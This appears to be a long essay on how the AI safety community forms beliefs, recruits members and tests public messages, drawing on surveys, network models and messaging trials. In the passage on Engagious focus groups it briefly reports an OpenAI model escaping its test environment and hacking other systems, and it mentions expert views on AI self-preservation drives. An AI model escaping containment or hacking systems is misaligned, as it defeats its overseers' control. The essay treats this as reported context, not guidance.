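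Deference is often sensible. Nobody can check everything, and a newcomer who trusts an experienced researcher will usually do better than one who trusts her own first impression. It becomes a problem when other people count the newcomer's agreement as separate evidence. If Bostrom persuades ten people and all ten talk to an eleventh, she hears ten opinions that rest on the same argument.

Secrecy makes such arguments harder to check. Ajeya Cotra, one of the interviewees, criticised MIRI and others for withholding results they feared would help companies build more powerful AI. She thought secrecy was a sign of weak work, because secret research gets little criticism and a researcher with impressive results would be more tempted to publish. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI against a separate criticism, that its work was too theoretical. He said that when MIRI did much of that work, there were no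 highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

These interviews date from an earlier period, and the sample was not representative. McLean chose people partly for their variety and partly because they were easy to reach, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, though many interviewees criticised it. The counts are minimums, because McLean did not raise every topic with every person. The answers are also some evidence against conformity, since McLean found more opposition to standard views than he had expected, and two interviewees explicitly rejected the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over.

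A group's average opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind or learning anything new about AI. Suppose five members put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and five put it at 50%, for an average of 30%. If three of the sceptics leave because they dislike the meetings, the average rises to about 39%.

Some departures are bitter. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. A prominent effective altruist publicly called one of the founders a traitor, which other members thought unfair. Others made the more careful complaint that forecasting groups, which need to hire people who are less worried about AI to counter their own bias, will stop doing so if those people use what they learn to speed AI up. If such groups then hire only people who are already worried, their forecasts will be weaker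 evidence that worry is justified.

### How honest groups settle on wrong answers

A group can reach the wrong conclusion even if nobody defers and everyone reasons well. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed this with computer models published in 2007 and 2010. In a simple version, doctors choose between an old treatment that they know works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a hunch and uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, then updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. The doctors learn about the new treatment only when one of them uses it.

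Suppose the new treatment is better, but the first few patients are unlucky. If every doctor hears every result, they may all return to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, a few who have not heard the early results continue with the new treatment, and their better results gradually spread. In Zollman's simulations, loosely connected groups took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the right answer.

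Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They took it up again only in the 1980s, when it turned out to be right.

In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor narrowed this result. They found that dense connections do harm mainly when a problem is hard, meaning that it has few researchers, little data and only a small difference between the options. When evidence is plentiful, sharing it widely does little damage and saves time. AI safety strategy looks more like the hard case, because few people work on it and they seldom find out whether a plan worked.

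One episode in the community's history resembles the model. Three of McLean's interviewees said the community had long underestimated public opinion and government policy as routes to safety. Most members considered policy a dead end, so few tried it and they saw little evidence that they were wrong. When MIRI turned to the public and policymakers in 2023, it found them more receptive than it had expected. The comparison is imperfect, because ChatGPT had changed the politics by then and an earlier attempt might well have failed.

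The same model also provides an argument for the community's insularity. The people around LessWrong were like the doctors who had not heard the bad news, because they kept studying a danger that most AI researchers had set aside. Closer contact with sceptical colleagues might have led them to stop. Their separation may therefore have helped AI research as a whole while making errors inside the community harder to correct.

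### How much a hundred opinions are worth

Deference, shared reading and the loss of sceptics all make it likelier that members will be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their average estimate then carries as much information as that of this many independent people:

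*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Variance measures how far an estimate tends to miss. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* correlated estimates has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and the average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the group counts for about 3.3 independent people. Recruiting more people like them hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, and even a thousand would count for about 3.3. Recruiting people from elsewhere helps much more. Two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, together count for about 5.4, which is more than the original hundred.

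The figure of 0.3 is an assumption. Measuring the real correlation would require many questions with known answers, and there are none about existential risk. At a correlation of 0.05, the same hundred people would count for about 17. The formula also uses the correlation between people's errors, and people can agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. A letter with a thousand signatures may therefore reflect a great deal of independent judgement or very little.

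### Why specialists disagree

Opinions about AI differ between professional groups, as we would expect if identity affects them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off and that will have no goals of its own, and they think warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Asked whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

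Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In the survey, 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and another part of the survey counts against Field's explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, ranging from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem to a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. A single short text is a weak test of persuasion, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that people who already worry about AI join the community and learn its vocabulary there.

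The sample was small. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers also knew less than other participants about some standard ideas in machine learning, so each group had gaps in its knowledge. Still, 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that the two camps mostly agree that the subject deserves attention.

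In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classed 82% of them as contradictory, compared with 37% of the pairs about AI and jobs.

The two sides of the debate on existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled in the long run, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

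Evidence can in principle settle disputes of this kind, but identity could still influence them even though they aren't moral disputes, because Kahan's experiments were also about factual questions. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts worked together for months and still converged very little. Their own method is limited to the arguments people make on a podcast, which may not be why they hold their views, and the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions.

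### Does working as a moderate protect judgement?

Members of the community disagree about which kinds of work are worst for a person's reasoning. Many say that people who deal with AI companies grow too friendly towards them. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, accepts this but argues that such work also has a large advantage. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned. By "radicals" he means people who campaign for costly restrictions, such as a pause. By "moderates" he means people like himself, who look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt and try to persuade them to spend a little more. His argument has six steps:

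1. People's reasoning adapts to the audience they have to persuade.
2. Moderates mostly have to persuade company staff, who know a great deal about AI and about their own companies. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and give the subject little time.
3. Well-informed listeners notice bluffing and attack the weak step in an argument. They also have things to teach, so Shlegeris expects these conversations to change his mind.
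4. Less informed listeners reward confidence and attention-grabbing claims. Radicals also have to maintain alliances with people who agree with them only for the moment.
5. Moderates make specific requests and can see whether companies act on them. Radicals find it harder to tell whether someone who claims to agree with them really does.
6. Moderate work therefore does more to keep a person's reasoning in good order.

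Shlegeris is enthusiastic about many radical projects and does not conclude that moderates have the better strategy. He also thinks that working at an AI company poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. His evidence is his own experience and his impression of campaigners, whom he often finds sloppy and out of touch. He wrote the post in about twenty minutes and later thought he should have spent longer on it.

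The second and third steps are the most open to challenge, because well-informed people can still be biased. One commenter pointed out that moderates get their feedback from reality through company staff, who interpret it for them, so over time they may accept the staff's assumptions about what is affordable or possible. Another commenter observed that most of the advantages would apply even more to a physicist, whose audience is even better informed. Moderates may reason more carefully partly because they have chosen easier questions. Working out which cheap measure a company could adopt next year is easier than working out how governments could stop a race, and moderates can be good at the first without having an answer to the second.

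Yudkowsky objected instead that moderates are selected for holding agreeable beliefs. In his view, people around Open Philanthropy rewarded one another for sounding reasonable and called anyone with less comfortable conclusions an extremist. He gave two reports from that circle as examples. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power transformative AI might need with that of biological brains, and her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%.

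Progress since then has made 2050 look much too late, and Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022. But other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky's attack gave the wrong year for Cotra's report and misdescribed one of Carlsmith's premises, and he accepted the factual corrections. Cotra's forecast had also given roughly a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. One commenter inferred from Yudkowsky's earlier statements that he would have said about 50%, a smaller difference than his tone suggested. Two failed forecasts cannot show that moderates do worse than radicals, because that would require a fair sample of forecasts from both.

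Shlegeris and Yudkowsky spent much of the exchange arguing about different things. One commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. Shlegeris defended moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky attacked moderate beliefs. Shlegeris's own beliefs are hardly moderate, since he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

The investor and essayist Paul Graham (2019) distinguishes intentional moderates, who choose the middle position and have to move when it moves, from accidental ones, who make up their own mind on each question. Yudkowsky's complaint applies to intentional moderates. Their forecasts should be easy to recognise, because they would change when respectable opinion changes, even without new evidence.

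A moderate strategy can still influence the beliefs of the people who use it. Someone who needs company staff to answer her messages has a reason to leave certain things unsaid, and she may eventually stop thinking them. One commenter compared this to regulatory capture, in which officials come to see an industry as the industry sees itself. People find it hard to believe that their friends are doing harm. Another commenter replied that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who are generally not the ones doing harm. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the community was too close to the leading companies. McLean also notes that contracts limit what some former employees can say about their old employers, in some cases for life.

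Shlegeris says that he can speak more bluntly in private, including to fairly large groups. He partly acknowledges that this protects his own judgement better than the community's, because people outside those conversations hear only the milder version. *You Aren’t in Charge of the Overton Window* argues against the wider habit of understating one's beliefs in the hope of gradually changing what the public will accept. If many people do this, they also mislead each other, because they infer mild beliefs from mild statements.

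Moderate work and campaigning probably both distort judgement, but about different things. A moderate's opinion deserves extra scrutiny on whether a company can be trusted, while a campaigner's opinion deserves it on technical details and on how well the campaign is going.

### Remedies

Graham also wrote the best-known advice on this problem, *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), which argues that people cannot think clearly about anything that has become part of their identity and should therefore let as few things into it as possible. The advice is easier to follow for labels than for attachments. A researcher can easily stop calling herself an effective altruist and still depend on the same friends and funder. The advice also has a drawback for a movement, because people who identify less with a cause are less likely to march in the rain for it or defend it when colleagues laugh.

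Many rationalists try to base their identity on good reasoning rather than on any particular conclusion. This makes it easier for them to change their minds about AI, as long as the group rewards doing so. But people who take pride in their reasoning may find it especially hard to admit that it was flawed.

Explicit research norms rely less on self-control. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight principles that journals, funders and companies could use to score research, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. As a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine had a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie was the only assessor. Even so, the upper limit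 of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is 28%.

Norms like these could help researchers catch flawed experiments. They would do much less to expose bad strategy, since members mostly settle strategy in forum posts, grant decisions and private conversations. The first laboratory to adopt the norms and report its failures may also look worse than rivals that hide theirs.

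Outside review addresses correlated errors most directly, because it brings in people who did not read the same books or apply to the same funders. Two of McLean's interviewees wanted more contact with academia, and two thought the community undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, said that AI safety researchers misunderstand human values because they do not consult social scientists. Outside reviewers can also understand the technology, since universities, as Transformer points out, laid the foundations of modern AI.

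Good reviewers are hard to find, though. Field found that many AI experts do not know the basic arguments about safety, and these experts may raise objections that the community answered years ago. People who know the arguments well are often already members. The community's donors would probably also pay for the review, which would give reviewers who want more work a reason to be gentle.

Forecasts that come due within a few years avoid some of these problems, because they can be checked against what happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly predictions about AI from experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In an earlier project, 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk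 Persuasion Tournament* scored these forecasts and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

Near-term accuracy is weak evidence of who is right about extinction risk. But it gives the community a reason to listen to good forecasters from outside, and repeated scoring could show whether its own members tend to be wrong in the same direction.

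## Who joins, who stays away and which messages move people to act

Outside reviewers can only partly help a community whose members arrived by the same few routes. Sociologists have studied closely how people join movements, and they usually find that someone the person knows brings them in.

### Recruitment through friends

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson gathered figures on how members had joined ten religious and political groups. In nine of the ten, most members had come in through a friend, relative or acquaintance who already belonged. Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow had studied, gained about four in five of its American members this way. The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which expected converts to move into a temple and give up their old lives. They soon had few outside friends left to invite,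 so they had to approach strangers in public places.

On this account, shared beliefs only partly explain who joins a movement. Most people who agree with a movement never join it, often because nobody asks them. Others are asked but have jobs or families that leave them no time.

Doug McAdam tested how much friends matter when joining is dangerous. In the Freedom Summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought students, most of them white, from northern universities to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 applicants who went with 239 who withdrew (about a quarter of the total). The forms asked why they wanted to go and whom the organisers should keep informed about their summer, so he could see who knew whom.

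In his 1986 article on the project, McAdam reported that the two groups expressed about equal commitment to the cause. Those who went belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work. They also had more ties to other volunteers, especially close friends, and on average listed more than twice as many of them. Having a friend who is also going makes the journey less frightening and dropping out more embarrassing.

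The comparison covers only people who had applied, so it cannot explain why most students never did. Students with activist friends may also have been more determined in ways that an application form does not capture. In 1993 McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen refined the finding by showing that a tie helped most when it supported an identity the applicant already valued, and that disapproval from parents or other important people could cancel the tie's effect.

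### When one friend is not enough

Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that people want to see several others take up a costly, risky or odd behaviour before they do so themselves. They called this kind of spread complex contagion. News of a job, by contrast, can spread through a single acquaintance.

Centola tested the idea in 2010 with 1,528 volunteers and an online health forum. He gave each volunteer a fixed set of "health buddies" and sent an email whenever one of them joined the forum. In some networks a volunteer's buddies were also buddies with each other, so the volunteer was likely to get several emails. In others Centola assigned the links at random, so news travelled further but each person tended to hear it only once. About 54% joined in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones.

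Joining a health forum takes little effort and carries almost no risk, so the experiment is only a weak test of a theory about risky behaviour. It still helps explain how AI safety recruits people. A student in Berkeley who lives with three alignment researchers hears about the subject repeatedly from people she likes, while a nurse in Leeds who reads one alarming article encounters it once. To reach nurses, a campaign would do better to win over several people in one union branch than one nurse in each of twenty hospitals. A single message may be enough for an online petition, because signing is easy and private.

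Tight clusters are good at getting people to act, but in Zollman's models close connections made a group more likely to settle on a wrong answer.

### What demanding groups gain

In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) and *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict churches often do better than lenient ones because strictness raises members' average commitment. Members produce a congregation together, so someone who rarely attends and barely sings benefits from the others' efforts while making the services worse. Rules about dress, diet or time put such people off and make life outside the group less attractive to those who stay. Each remaining member then gets more out of belonging. Iannaccone found that members of stricter American denominations attended more often and gave away more of their income. He also thought a group could be too strict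 and drive away people it needed.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people sympathise with a cause, and the time they would give is spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours a week. If the group admits only those willing to give at least *d* hours, it has 100(10 − *d*) members, who give an average of (10 + *d*)/2 hours each. Their combined time is 50(100 − *d*²) hours a week, so raising the demand increases the average member's hours but lowers the total.

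Screening is therefore worthwhile only if committed colleagues make each hour of work more valuable. If the value of an hour is proportional to the group's average commitment, the total value of the group's work is 25(10 − *d*)(10 + *d*)², which is greatest when *d* is 10/3, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

| Minimum hours | Members | Average hours | Total hours | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
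| 0 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 6.0 | 4,800 | 28,800 |
| 3⅓ | 667 | 6.7 | 4,444 | 29,630 |
| 5 | 500 | 7.5 | 3,750 | 28,125 |
| 8 | 200 | 9.0 | 1,800 | 16,200 |

A research group should require something of people who want to join, because its members depend on one another's quality, but a campaign should require as little as possible if it wants to show a legislator how many voters care. A community that sets one entrance requirement for both purposes will serve at least one of them badly.

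Real entrance requirements also measure things other than commitment. Reading hundreds of thousands of words of forum posts, moving to Berkeley or living on a six-month grant is hard for people without spare time or savings, however worried they are about AI. An in-joke on a placard keeps people out without testing their commitment.

The benefits of strictness are less certain for secular groups. In a 2003 study of 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found that religious communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members. They found no such relationship among secular communes.

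Recruitment through friends narrows a group even if it has no entrance requirement, because people's friends tend to resemble them. Suppose four in five of the people men recruit are men, and half of the people women recruit are women. If *w* is the share of women among the recruiters, the share of women among the recruits is 0.2(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*. Over many rounds of recruitment, women's share of the group settles at about 29%, whatever it was at the start and even if nobody turns a woman away.

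### Two ways into AI safety

The professional route is better established. A newcomer might take a free online course from BlueDot Impact, talk to a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, and then apply to a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs participants with experienced researchers for a few months. Jobs and grants come after that. The route is demanding, partly because alignment research needs technical skill. But people already in the field choose who advances at almost every step, and knowing some of them helps.

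PauseAI asks much less of people at the start. A volunteer can write to a legislator or attend a local chapter meeting. Chapter organisers then train new organisers, so growth depends less on paid staff. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several people who attended one weekend gathering later met their own members of the European Parliament.

PauseAI has also reached people through other groups' networks. It organised the London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

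The march described in Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* drew a more varied crowd than an AI safety meeting would. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came together, and other marchers worried about data centres and water. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence gave a traditional AI safety worry, that an AI might turn him into a paperclip. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated that week's AI news, but the marchers the reporter asked about it had not been following it. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* also describes a mix of scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren in the growing grassroots opposition.

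Surveys cover only parts of the community, mostly its professional side. In early 2024 AE Studio, a technology company with an alignment team, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and roughly twice as many effective altruists. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the researchers and two to one among the effective altruists. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of effective altruists, about three quarters of respondents were white and about two thirds were men. Personal contacts and 80,000 Hours were among the most common ways into effective altruism. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes the wider civil society response to AI as small and concentrated in the Global North.

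These surveys relied on volunteers and are a few years old, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But those flaws can't fully explain a gap of nine men to one woman. Machine learning is itself heavily male, which explains part of the gap, but much less of it in jobs that need no technical training, such as campaigning or policy work.

### Who worries about AI

Women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned than average about AI's negative effects in a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Optimists were more likely to be male and better off. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws heavily on the results.

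More people worried about what AI would do to relationships (60%) than about jobs (57%). Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. In British polling from May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

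Many people worry about AI, but they rank it below other problems. Seismic's respondents put AI behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. An estimated 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came up in 58% of answers and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%.

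Sources disagree about whether concern over loss of control has fallen. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. A paper by Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, cites the same survey among others but puts the figure at around 60% and steady. The two figures could come from different survey questions, and until someone rules that out, the reported fall is a poor basis for strategy.

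Trippenbach and colleagues connect worry about AI to a broader grievance. People who are doing well tend to trust institutions and see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people who are doing badly see it as one more thing that others impose on them. That would explain why someone can dislike AI intensely and still rank it low among their concerns, since they have many other grievances.

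Seismic also looked for people who might act. It asked respondents to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposed statements, then sorted them into twenty groups with a clustering method. It picked out five groups that combined concern about AI, or jobs exposed to it, with a habit of civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of the five, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and the "World Guardians", because they vote, know about AI and tend to get involved. The Tech-Positive Urbanites are also often highly educated. A campaign that starts with the easiest recruits may therefore attract people much like its current members, while the most worried people don't join.

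### Concern, intention and action

*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding appeal on Manifund, calls the distance between worry and participation a "mobilization gap". Other movements have this gap too. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured it before a huge Dutch demonstration against nuclear missiles in 1983. In the community they surveyed, about three quarters of people sympathised with the demonstration's aims, about a tenth intended to go and 4% went.

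A message can therefore succeed at one stage and fail at the next. A climate campaign in Britain has produced figures for all three stages. Since spring 2026, local groups there have screened a 50-minute film about climate and nature and then discussed it. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that the share of attendees who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% to 83%. Among those surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. Each additional screening in a constituency was associated with a 17% rise in the weekly odds that its member of Parliament would sign the campaign's call.

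These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a sample skewed towards good results. People who go to a climate film are already worried, and the keenest are the most likely to stay for two hours. Constituencies with many screenings probably had active campaigners before the first one.

### The Social Change Lab trial

In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a preregistered experiment on AI that avoided this problem of self-selection. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* summarises the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. Human extinction came last, with 14.

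The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The study measured action as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But that total combines readers of every text, so it doesn't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often.

The trial also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now or that affected people they felt responsible for. However, anger can't be randomly assigned, so the link between anger and action may exist because people already inclined to act became angrier as they read.

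The issues that frighten people most may also differ from those that move them to act. In research by Social Change Lab that Transformer saw around the time of the trial, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. Data centres are less frightening than armed drones, but they are built in specific places, and a council can refuse them planning permission.

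The LessWrong post supports the ranking by comparing a march with a petition. The February march drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes a day. Comparing two petitions or two marches would be fairer.

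### Testing eighteen messages in America

Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested eighteen messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times on average.

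Messages about jobs ranked first. Messages about children ranked second and were the most consistent. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall. It was worst or second-worst for most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Forced choices of this kind rank messages well but don't measure how strong each one is. Even if all eighteen made people want to march, one would still come last. The study had no control group, and participants didn't have to do anything after choosing. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a whole theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

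The two studies also differ on jobs, which ranked first in America but scored a middling 58 in Britain. This may be partly because the American study did not test an environmental theme, which might have outscored jobs. Focus groups suggest another reason. Americans said they cared deeply about work, but many thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely connected their worry about jobs with politics.

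Why does extinction do badly? Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons:

- People push away reminders of death. The authors rely here on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their existing view of the world.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself within months feels unrealistic.
- People engage with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

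Their experiment ranks messages but does not test any of these explanations. The first has the weakest support. Many Labs 4, a large multi-lab replication, failed to reproduce a classic effect of reminding people of death. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also did moderately well, even though it is grim. That result points towards the third explanation, because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima.

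The history of nuclear protest poses a problem for the whole argument, because the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved many Americans with a story about the end of their world. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, when millions of people still remembered bombed cities.

If familiarity is what counts, campaigners could make catastrophe more concrete instead of dropping it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling text told the story of one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. The story was the only invented one in the set and took place in the future, yet it was more compelling than real news reports of present harms. Readers can apparently care about a future harm if it happens to a particular person. The American test found storytelling less effective, but its messages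 were a line or so long, which leaves little room for a story.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) proposes using both current problems and catastrophic risk. In two rounds in July and August 2026, conservative and liberal focus groups used dials to record their reactions to messages as they heard them. The narrative that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. The escape gave campaigners a real event that linked current problems to catastrophe. However, focus groups are small, and dial reactions don't show whether people will act, for example by writing to a senator.

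### Showing that action works

Which harm a message describes may matter less than whether people think they can do anything about it. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, ran a trial with 3,493 British adults on a different subject, the right to protest. They compared the effects of five messages defending that right with those of an unrelated text. All five made attitudes more favourable, and three made people more willing to act. Only the message that gave examples of successful protests increased clicks to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament, by two percentage points.

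That message had the largest effect on willingness to act and the smallest on attitudes, so a campaigner who had tested only attitudes would have rejected it. The message with the largest effect on attitudes described companies using the courts against protesters, and it worked mainly by making people angry. Ostarek and colleagues think anger helps more with recruiting people than with keeping them involved.

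Climate research points the same way. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and Kantorowicz, 2026) compared 17 strategies on more than 31,000 Americans and found that messages about collective impact and positive emotions increased engagement most. Neither study concerned AI, but "everyone dies" is an unusually bad starting point for showing people that their letter will make a difference, unless the next sentence describes something that a government could do and has done before.

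### Recruits to a different cause

Someone who joins to oppose a local data centre can win without helping the AI safety community. If the company builds in the next state instead, the same model will still be trained. Workers who fear for their jobs might reasonably settle for retraining money or a tax on automation, neither of which makes a powerful AI system easier to control. A reader of Transformer objected that loss of control means an AI acting against its overseers, which is not an extension of job displacement.

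In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that safety advocates are creating a mass movement they cannot control. Once it exists, its members decide its goals. Requiring less commitment attracts more members, but it also makes the movement easier to redirect away from what its founders intended.

Different harms may require the same safeguards. Rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight could both protect a child from a chatbot and help a regulator notice a dangerous model. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British teenager. After her death, a coroner pointed to the effects of online content, and public attention turned from bad posts to the design of the platforms. The resulting Online Safety Act covers much more than the harm that prompted it, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The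 post describes the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI as its least proven claim. A chatbot law, for example, can require age checks without addressing whether anyone could shut the model down.

People can also change their minds after they join. Someone who joins out of concern for her child may stay long enough to meet people who worry about losing control of AI, and the research on friendship suggests they would influence her more than a leaflet could. None of these experiments followed recruits for months to see whether this happens.

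The experiments also measure average reactions, which can hide the unusual ones that a small movement depends on. Suppose one message persuades 5% of readers to sign a petition, and another persuades only one in a thousand but turns that person into an organiser for ten years. A test of average willingness would favour the first. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they and other members of the community were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". A message about extinction may therefore work poorly on the general public and still recruit organisers.

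### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers have the opposite worry, that dramatic warnings distract people from the discrimination and misinformation that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. According to the University of Zurich, where the research took place, respondents were in any case much more worried about present risks than about catastrophe.

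This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect individual readers, who can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. Newspapers, donors and parliaments are more constrained, because a front page, grant or debate devoted to superintelligence cannot also go to biased hiring software. Experiments on individual readers don't test whether superintelligence displaces other issues in these institutions.

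## Whether AI safety should join a broad coalition

Groups that worry about different harms from AI can compete for a parliament's limited time or ask for something together. Many campaigners want the AI safety community to find partners among trade unions, parents' groups, churches, artists and opponents of data centres. Others think the community would lose its purpose or credibility by joining with them.

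### What counts as a coalition

*Social movement coalitions*, a research review by Van Dyke and Amos (2017), says that in a coalition "distinct organizations pool resources to pursue shared goals". These resources can include money, staff or protesters. Some coalitions exist for a single event, such as PauseAI's London march with Pull the Plug, while others are named alliances that last for years.

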